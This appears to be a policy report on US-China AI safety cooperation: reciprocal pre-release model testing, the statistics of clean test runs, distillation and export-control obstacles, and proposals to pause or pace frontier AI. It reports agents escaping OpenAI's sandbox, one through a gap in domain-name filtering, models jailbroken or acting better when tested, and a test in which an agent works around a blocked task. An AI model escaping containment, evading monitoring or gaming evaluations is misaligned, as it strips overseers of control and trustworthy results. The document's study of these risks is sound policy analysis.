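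China requires providers of generative AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and file their models and algorithms with registries run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. The rule also applies to foreign models, and MacCarthy notes that China has not approved any American ones. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A model could pass that test and still be very good at breaking into networks.

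American testers have more experience than their Chinese counterparts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but the US government has disclaimed the power to require a test. Chinese regulators can keep a model off the market, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that frontier safety research is a younger field in China. Asia Society finds that within each country, the bodies with authority often lack the specialists to evaluate a model.

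### How a reciprocal test might run

Anyone who wants to see how direct access would work has to reconstruct it from these domestic arrangements. The numbers here are illustrative.

CAISI is the obvious American tester. China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. CnAISDA is a network of institutions, several of which build models, so it would need a separate testing team that could not pass anything to colleagues. The alternative is a neutral body that tests for both sides. Singapore might be acceptable to both governments, but a neutral body would need some years to hire people as good as CAISI's.

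The developer's government would test first, with the safeguards off, and could use the first half of the 30-day window in the executive order. The foreign testers would get the last two weeks and would see the model with its safeguards on, as the public soon will. Anthropic already divides access in a similar way. Its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners. A Chinese tester could examine a model like Fable without getting the hacking abilities of one like Mythos. The tester would learn what an ordinary user can get out of the model, but would have to rely on the American tester's account of what it could do without safeguards.

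The tasks would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks, testers could ask the model to break into software written for the test, so that a success would not expose a real flaw. For biological weapons, they could ask about harmless steps that are hard for the same reasons as the steps in making a weapon. For loss of control, they could give an AI agent a long job in a sealed environment, block the easiest way to finish it, and watch whether the agent stops or works around the block. Half the questions might come from a shared list and half from each tester's private list, since a developer can train a model to do well on questions the developer has seen.

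The developer would log each query to check that the testers were not copying the model, and the testers would log each answer so that nobody could dispute the findings later. A cap of, say, 50,000 queries would still allow a serious test. The testers would receive the model's final answers but not its intermediate reasoning, because the reasoning is especially useful for training a copy.

The developer and its government would see the full results first and have a few days to fix what they could. The other country's officials would receive a short summary, and its companies would receive nothing.

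A foreign tester could hardly have more power over a release than the home government has, and under the executive order the American government has none. A veto would also tempt a rival's testers to find a problem with every successful product. A more realistic rule would let them object in writing and require a written answer before the release. A somewhat stronger rule would delay the release by a week if the home tester could reproduce the problem. This condition would guard against unfounded objections, because the home tester has no interest in delaying its own country's model without good reason.

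### Rivals and allies that have tested each other's models

CAISI has tested Chinese models without permission because many of them are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique, one of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, did a preliminary analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Just Security rightly takes as evidence that such reviews are feasible. But a government will not volunteer an unreleased model if it expects its rival to publicize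 bad results, so a reciprocal scheme would need a rule against publishing results without the developer's consent.

Allied governments have gone further, and Britain has already tested leading American models before release. In 2024 its AI safety institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That November an international network of such institutes held its first joint exercise, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, on an open-weight model from Meta. China does not belong to the network. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, a closed model, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

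The closest precedent between rivals is from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic's testers reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Anthropic's own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's testers reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Each company learned about its own models from testers who had good reason to look for faults. But all the models were already on sale, so neither company put a launch at risk. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed on another round in 2026, again for public models. A first round between the United States and China would probably take a long time to arrange, given that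 two companies in the same city have found it difficult to agree on a second.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* attempts without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

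Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can rule out only failure rates above 1%. If the true rate were just under that, a million similar requests from the public would produce almost 10,000 failures. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass all 300 runs about three times out of four.

| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | above 1 in 100 |
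| 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | above 1 in 1,000,000 |

The resources needed rise quickly when each run is a long task for an agent. If a run takes an hour, testers would have to keep about 90 going at once, day and night, to finish 30,000 in two weeks. They would also exceed the cap of 50,000 queries, because an agent may need hundreds of queries for a single task.

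Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the runs are independent and that they resemble what people will later do with the model. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not independent trials, since a model that refuses the first will probably refuse most of the others. Attackers also keep changing their requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random. The thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. But within three days of the launch, the US government had a report from Amazon researchers who had found a narrow way round the safeguards.

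Testing is much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. A single run in which the model builds a working attack proves that it can, even if every other run is clean. This is useful for two governments that distrust each other, because the developer's own tester can repeat the run and see the same result.

API access also leaves some problems unaddressed. Developers change their models after release, so the governments would need a separate way to check that the model on sale is the one tested. Anthropic, for example, trained and added a new safeguard to Fable 5 within three weeks of its launch. Some models may also behave better when they detect a test. The most serious omission is internal use, because a company can run a new model on its own work for months before release. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did so inside the company's own operations,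 and a test in the last two weeks before launch would come too late for an accident of that kind. To cover such accidents, the governments would have to start the testing period when a company first uses a model internally, a date that companies guard closely.

### Copying a model through its answers

American officials worry most about distillation. Axios reported in August that senior members of the Trump administration were complaining more loudly about Chinese companies using it to copy American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Giving a Chinese institution early API access looks to such critics like an official invitation to do the same.

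A limit on queries would partly address the risk of testers copying the model. A cap of 50,000 is about 0.3% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those to DeepSeek, three times the cap, so a test allowance used entirely for copying might still be worth something. Checking the content of queries protects better than limiting their number. A developer with a full log would soon notice if testers assigned to ask about computer intrusions began collecting thousands of solved mathematics problems.

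A better reply is that the test would give a copier little that it couldn't get anyway. American companies do not officially serve users in China, but MacCarthy reports that their models are popular with Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through proxies abroad. Once a model is on general sale, a company that wants to copy it can open thousands of accounts. At worst, the test would give that company a small sample two weeks early. This reply fails for a model like Mythos, which its developer does not intend to sell widely. A sensible agreement would leave such models to the home government's testers.

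Competing companies have already separated testing from other uses. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking terms of service that forbid using the model to build a competitor, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. A licence for foreign testers could include the same distinction, with the loss of all access as the penalty for copying.

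### Test questions and weaknesses as secrets

Good test questions about biological weapons reveal what the people who wrote them know about making such weapons. If CAISI sent these questions to a model on a Chinese company's servers, the company's log would contain them. Chinese testers would face the same problem with American servers. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable, so a Chinese institution's queries would stay on an American company's computers for a month. According to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities have already told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

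Testers can learn a good deal without sharing their most sensitive questions. They can ask about harmless stand-ins, or let the developer's own government run the sensitive questions and report only a score. For cyberattacks, the United States has already largely decided what it can share. The executive order classifies the government's benchmarking process, so any tests shared with China would have to be unclassified. Those tests would be easier, and a model could pass them and still be dangerous.

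The weaknesses that testers find are sensitive too. A Chinese tester who discovered a jailbreak in an American model could report it, or could pass it to an intelligence service to use after the release. The best safeguard is the developer's log, which would contain the jailbreak. Anthropic's engineers could read the query that worked and block it before launch, even if the tester never mentioned it. A jailbreak spread over many innocent-looking queries would be harder to spot, but a tester with such a method could just as easily wait two weeks and try it as a customer.

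### Export controls in both countries

Sending answers from an American model to a tester in Beijing may also require an export licence. Three advisory opinions that the US Commerce Department issued between 2009 and 2014 held that using software over a network is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The department departed from that view in June 2026.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Officials had acted on the report from Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and in one case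 to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that much weaker models could do the same, and later named Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among them. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already offered.

On 26 June the department let trusted partners on a list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. According to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the decision was based on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. By then Anthropic had trained a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested it.

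Lawyers found the order remarkable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department often sends such private letters to makers of chip equipment, but had never sent one that shut out every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two steps as new: treating a model as a controlled item and treating API access as a release of it. Congress seems to have thought that the department lacked the power to treat API access this way. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes a bill, which the House passed in January 2026, that would extend export controls to remote use of American technology.

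Withdrawing the order did not settle the legal question. One of the department's two grounds was the danger that foreign military intelligence services, including China's, would get hold of the models, and a testing body answerable to the Chinese government would clearly raise that concern. No American company would open an API to such a body without written permission. The letter of 26 June is a usable precedent, since it exempted named users of one model. The Commerce Department could do the same for a list of Chinese testers, for two weeks at a time, without waiting for Congress.

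On paper, Chinese law would be easier to satisfy. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would place 23 AI technologies under export control. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft would cover large models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models ranked in the global top ten on certain measures. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). But the ministries distinguished between moving the technology abroad and letting customers use it from abroad, and access through an API falls outside the controls.

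The draft therefore favours API testing over the alternatives. CAISI could send queries to a Chinese model on a server in Hangzhou, but a Chinese company might need a licence to put a copy of the model on CAISI's computers, and would be barred from doing so if it had trained the model on sensitive national data. However, the exemption was written for customers, and a foreign government testing an unreleased model is not a typical customer. The real obstacle may be political. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export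 Controls*. If the government chose to keep those models inside China, it would be unlikely to let CAISI test them before release.

### Models that nobody can recall

If testers find a serious problem in a closed model after its release, the developer can fix it or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the order. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do either, because thousands of people may have copies by the end of the first day, and some of them will remove the safeguards with further training.

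Critics conclude that testing is pointless for open models, where China is strongest. They add that the United States would gain nothing from Chinese permission, since CAISI can download an open model as soon as it is released. MacCarthy would instead put the duty on the companies that distribute models, allowing cloud providers and platforms such as Hugging Face to host a foreign open model only after it had passed American safety tests. That would keep an unsafe model out of most American businesses, but it would do little to stop a criminal group from getting a copy from a server in another country.

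Early access is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because a finding about an open model can change the outcome only before the parameters are published. With two weeks' warning, Moonshot could hold back the parameters and offer the model through its own API for a few months while it worked on the problem. The developer would also have to let the foreign testers retrain the model on its servers and test the result, because an open model's safeguards are only as good as their resistance to retraining.

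Neither government's present rules would force a delay. The American framework does not regulate open models once they are released, and the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, which would reduce the problem for those models. For the models that remain open, a week's delay after a confirmed finding would harm the developer far less than the same finding would harm everyone else if it came a day after release.

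## The case for a pause or a slower pace

A rule that delays a model by a week when testers confirm a serious problem is already a very short pause. Advocates of restraint want governments to be able to stop or slow development much earlier and for much longer. Many also support notices and tests, but they doubt that either would do much to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which worries them most.

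### What notice and testing leave unchanged

Neither advance notice nor pre-release testing makes anyone build more slowly, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that speed has become a danger in itself. By his account, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each model shortens the work on the next one while careful evaluation takes as long as before, testers will fall further behind with every generation.

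Some of the worst accidents may also happen before developers have a release to announce or a finished model to test, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that strayed just as far from its developers' intentions could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's guess, but it extrapolates from a smaller accident that had already happened.

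A test result is also of little use if nobody can act on it. Under the June executive order, the US government cannot require a developer to stop, and a developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. If the danger is discovered only once a model is finished, governments have to control everyone who could run that model as well as everyone who could train another. The paper therefore proposes stopping well short of the danger and accepting that this might be too early.

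How much caution this justifies depends on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened. But the case for a halt doesn't depend on a precise figure, only on the risk being far above what governments tolerate from, say, nuclear power stations. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million will find most of the proposals below excessive.

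The same paper explains why the United States and China would have to act together. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two countries persuaded or compelled the rest of the world to join.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

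Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty. The institute is an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council that could change the rules quickly. The central rule would limit how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model.

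| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| below 10²² | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval in advance, and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ | prohibited |

These limits are strict enough to rule out training another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. China's draft export controls begin at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training altogether. The treaty would still let people use existing models.

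To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather them in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. By a rough calculation, 16 would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the level at which training would be banned.

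That margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as one at today's prohibited level in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. They use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress.

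For this reason the draft also bans research that would advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. It exempts specialised applications, such as self-driving cars. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its methods for detecting violations include interviews and whistleblowers. If a country openly built superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

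The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist, so they propose four stages that start with confidence-building and transparency and end with the full agreement. The second stage includes advance notice, which advocates of small steps also want. The two camps could therefore work together for some time before they disagreed about what comes next, though advocates of a halt fear that there isn't much time.

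### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a different proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. People in the White House, including Vice President JD Vance, had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* describes what its authors think governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The American president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, according to Rodriguez and Cox's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher.

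*A short summary of AI 2040* sets out a sequence that begins with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops new training runs, while data centres keep running existing models for their users. After negotiations, which would probably be long, training resumes under a regime called "total research transparency". Every frontier company would have to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Either government could then see what the other's companies were working on and ask for a ban on anything it considered dangerous. Each government would still regulate its own companies.

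Scher and colleagues want to stop the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A would slow much of it and publish the rest. A critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* argued that free publication drives the field forward, and proposed restricting it to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant objected that if the laboratories then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. Under Plan A everyone would know it, so the plan depends heavily on spotting such research early enough to ban it.

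Plan A is far less precise than a treaty. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, places it halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The team behind Plan A has also become less willing to wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on 1 December, Lifland (2026) argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

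### The companies' calls to slow down

The most prominent calls for restraint in 2026 came from people who run AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the heads of two rival companies endorsed it almost at once.

Amodei said that pacing means developers taking enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirming that they have done so, rather than a halt to training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments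 where competition law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify their compliance.

For that last step, he ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. In November he added that the United States should maintain export controls while pursuing such coordination, a condition China is unlikely to welcome.

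Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI and promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had told staff shortly before that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel) but set out no terms of his own.

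Some of the industry's senior researchers had already gone further than Musk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and as calling on governments to make international coordination a top priority. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

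On 30 November, Amodei gave figures for his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but supports legislation to slow recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and is also delaying its next run of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

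Lifland's group estimated how much these measures would delay AI development. Its median forecast is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's researchers would keep working. The group favours a much longer slowdown and stresses that its forecasts are very uncertain. Still, the pretraining estimate suggests that a long delay to one stage of development can cause a much shorter delay overall.

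Those who want a full stop were unimpressed by Anthropic's offer to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not be enough, and he now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85.

### Pacing as a subject for the official dialogue

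The United States and China could discuss a slower pace long before agreeing to one, as the Center for American Progress urged in September. Its report, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggests that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they could deliver. The center hopes this would create room to keep humans in control of AI despite the competition.

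This is the least demanding proposal for restraint, and it would not slow AI development by itself. But the two governments would need some of its results before they could negotiate anything stronger. For example, they cannot agree to stop at a danger sign until they agree on what counts as one.

A cruder deal would need less discussion. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, on the theory that recursive self-improvement needs much extra capacity. The limit would also hold back ordinary uses of AI, since the same data centres serve customers. Kokotajlo has suggested a more targeted rule that would reserve, for instance, 80% of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20% for research and development.

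### What would stop, and for how long

| Proposal | What it stops or limits | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | possibly decades | strong evidence that alignment works, and controls on misuse |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | all new training runs | until negotiations succeed | a joint regime, under which training resumes slowly |
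| Immediate American pause (Lifland) | AI research and development in the United States | during talks with China | a deal, or clear signs that China will race anyway |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | the end of the period, unless a regulator extends it |
| Data-centre limit | new computing capacity | open to negotiation | open to negotiation |

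None of these proposals would take today's models away from their users. Amodei's legislation would also let the government block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, in effect pausing deployment one model at a time. Lifland supports this but prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about whether a model is safe. Such disputes would be worse between rivals, since American and Chinese officials could argue for months about whether a Chinese model was safe enough to release. An agreed limit on the number of computing operations would leave less room for argument.

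### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in. Axios described the pause more narrowly, as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

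The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, which 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes. An agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of domain-name requests, which turn a web address into a numerical one. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later.

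OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and running them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and customers kept their access to ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run, even though that run already penalised escapes, and planned a new one with more safeguards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and its expectation that it would have to pause again.

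A leading company can therefore stop frontier training at short notice and keep its business running, which removes one practical objection to a pause, at least a short one. After its own incidents that summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some of its training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

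In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common belief that coordination is nearly impossible, noting that four of the people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. A few chief executives who agree about the danger could, in principle, agree to wait.

OpenAI's experience is no evidence of how the American or Chinese government would behave if they agreed to pause for years. The company's second pause lasted 11 days, too short for a rival to gain much. OpenAI also chose its own condition for restarting, and did not need to know whether anyone in China had stopped. A government that paused for years would need to know whether its competitors had stopped, because one that kept training in secret could build up a significant lead.

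### Objections to a pause

A pause would delay any benefits the next models might bring. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. They reply that existing models and specialised tools would remain available, and that a delay is better than an irreversible catastrophe. But the delay would also be irreversible for patients who die during it. The reply is therefore much stronger if specialised tools can deliver most of the medical progress, and nobody yet knows whether they can.

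Critics also ask what researchers would do with the time. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues want a far longer pause. They doubt that AI can do most of the alignment research after a short one, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be unsafe to rely on.

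A harder problem is that chips and better algorithms could keep accumulating during a pause. Suppose training stopped for three years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. When the pause ended, developers would have 216 times (8 × 27) as much effective computing power as when it began. They could then make several years of progress in a burst, with little time to study each step. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the stored-up computing power "dry tinder" and warns that a badly run pause could waste the political will for a better one and leave the world worse off. It still says that a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

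The draft agreement deals with this by restricting research as well as training. With algorithms frozen, the same three years would multiply effective computing power by 8 rather than 216. The agreement would still allow monitored chip production, so it would reduce the burst without preventing it. Plan A lets computing power grow while holding back algorithms, which makes an unexpected breakthrough more dangerous. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion would instead severely limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A limit on chips also has a practical advantage, because chip factories are easier to track than new algorithms.

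Others worry about the power a halt would give governments to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave the most powerful technology ever built in the hands of between one and ten people. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is a long way off, people will have accepted extensive surveillance for little protection.

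Any pause might also collapse. *Executive summary*, an account of Plan A, predicts that a complete and permanent halt would fail within years or decades, perhaps in a worse political climate, and notes that the chance of a successful secret project rises with time. Plan A therefore calls for a way to undo what the two countries build under the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two options. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the countries could build them on neutral ground, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Either way, each government would have to give its main rival the means to disable some of its most valuable computers.

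## What critics in Washington and Beijing fear from an agreement

Neither government is likely to let its main rival shut down its data centres, and many critics object to far weaker agreements. Critics in Washington fear that talks will lead the United States to lose its lead in AI, while those in Beijing fear that "safety" will become another reason for holding China back. American controls on chip exports add to both worries. The Washington critics mostly want tighter controls, which critics in Beijing already see as evidence that the United States really wants to hold China back.

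### The lead-first position in Washington

Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, yet he puts staying ahead of China above anything the talks might produce. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was "China getting ahead of us", which he ranked above safety and job losses, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). That month Trump also played down calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

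Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists, and treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He also expects China to regard any limit on its AI as arms control. Leading strategists in the Chinese military call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and argue that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

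McGuire concludes that China will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. In May he put the American lead at eight months and estimated that much tighter chip controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then want an agreement, because even modest limits on American models would make China safer. He argues that China would also comply, for fear that the United States would detect cheating and retaliate.

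Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, focuses more on how a close race affects safety. It argues that if Chinese companies are just behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months is achievable and would ease that pressure. It also says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had access. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and asks Washington to promote American AI abroad. Its commercial interest in the policy is a reason to check the paper's figures, but doesn't refute the argument.

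### Talks with tighter controls, or no talks

Both McGuire and Anthropic support talks, though McGuire would limit them to safety and exclude chip controls. Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon, proposes something similar in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He wants a "competition floor", below which the two countries would coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI. The United States would compete without restraint above that floor and tighten its controls. Beall reports that the Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met all raised the same complaints in the same order, starting with export controls. He takes this as a sign that American policy is working.

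Others see no use in an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that treaties bind the two countries unequally, because courts make American companies obey the law, while the Chinese Communist Party can exempt its own. Dodge and Hochberg therefore expect that China would sign, cheat, and gain on the United States, which would have slowed down. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny China technology, and they propose no joint measures.

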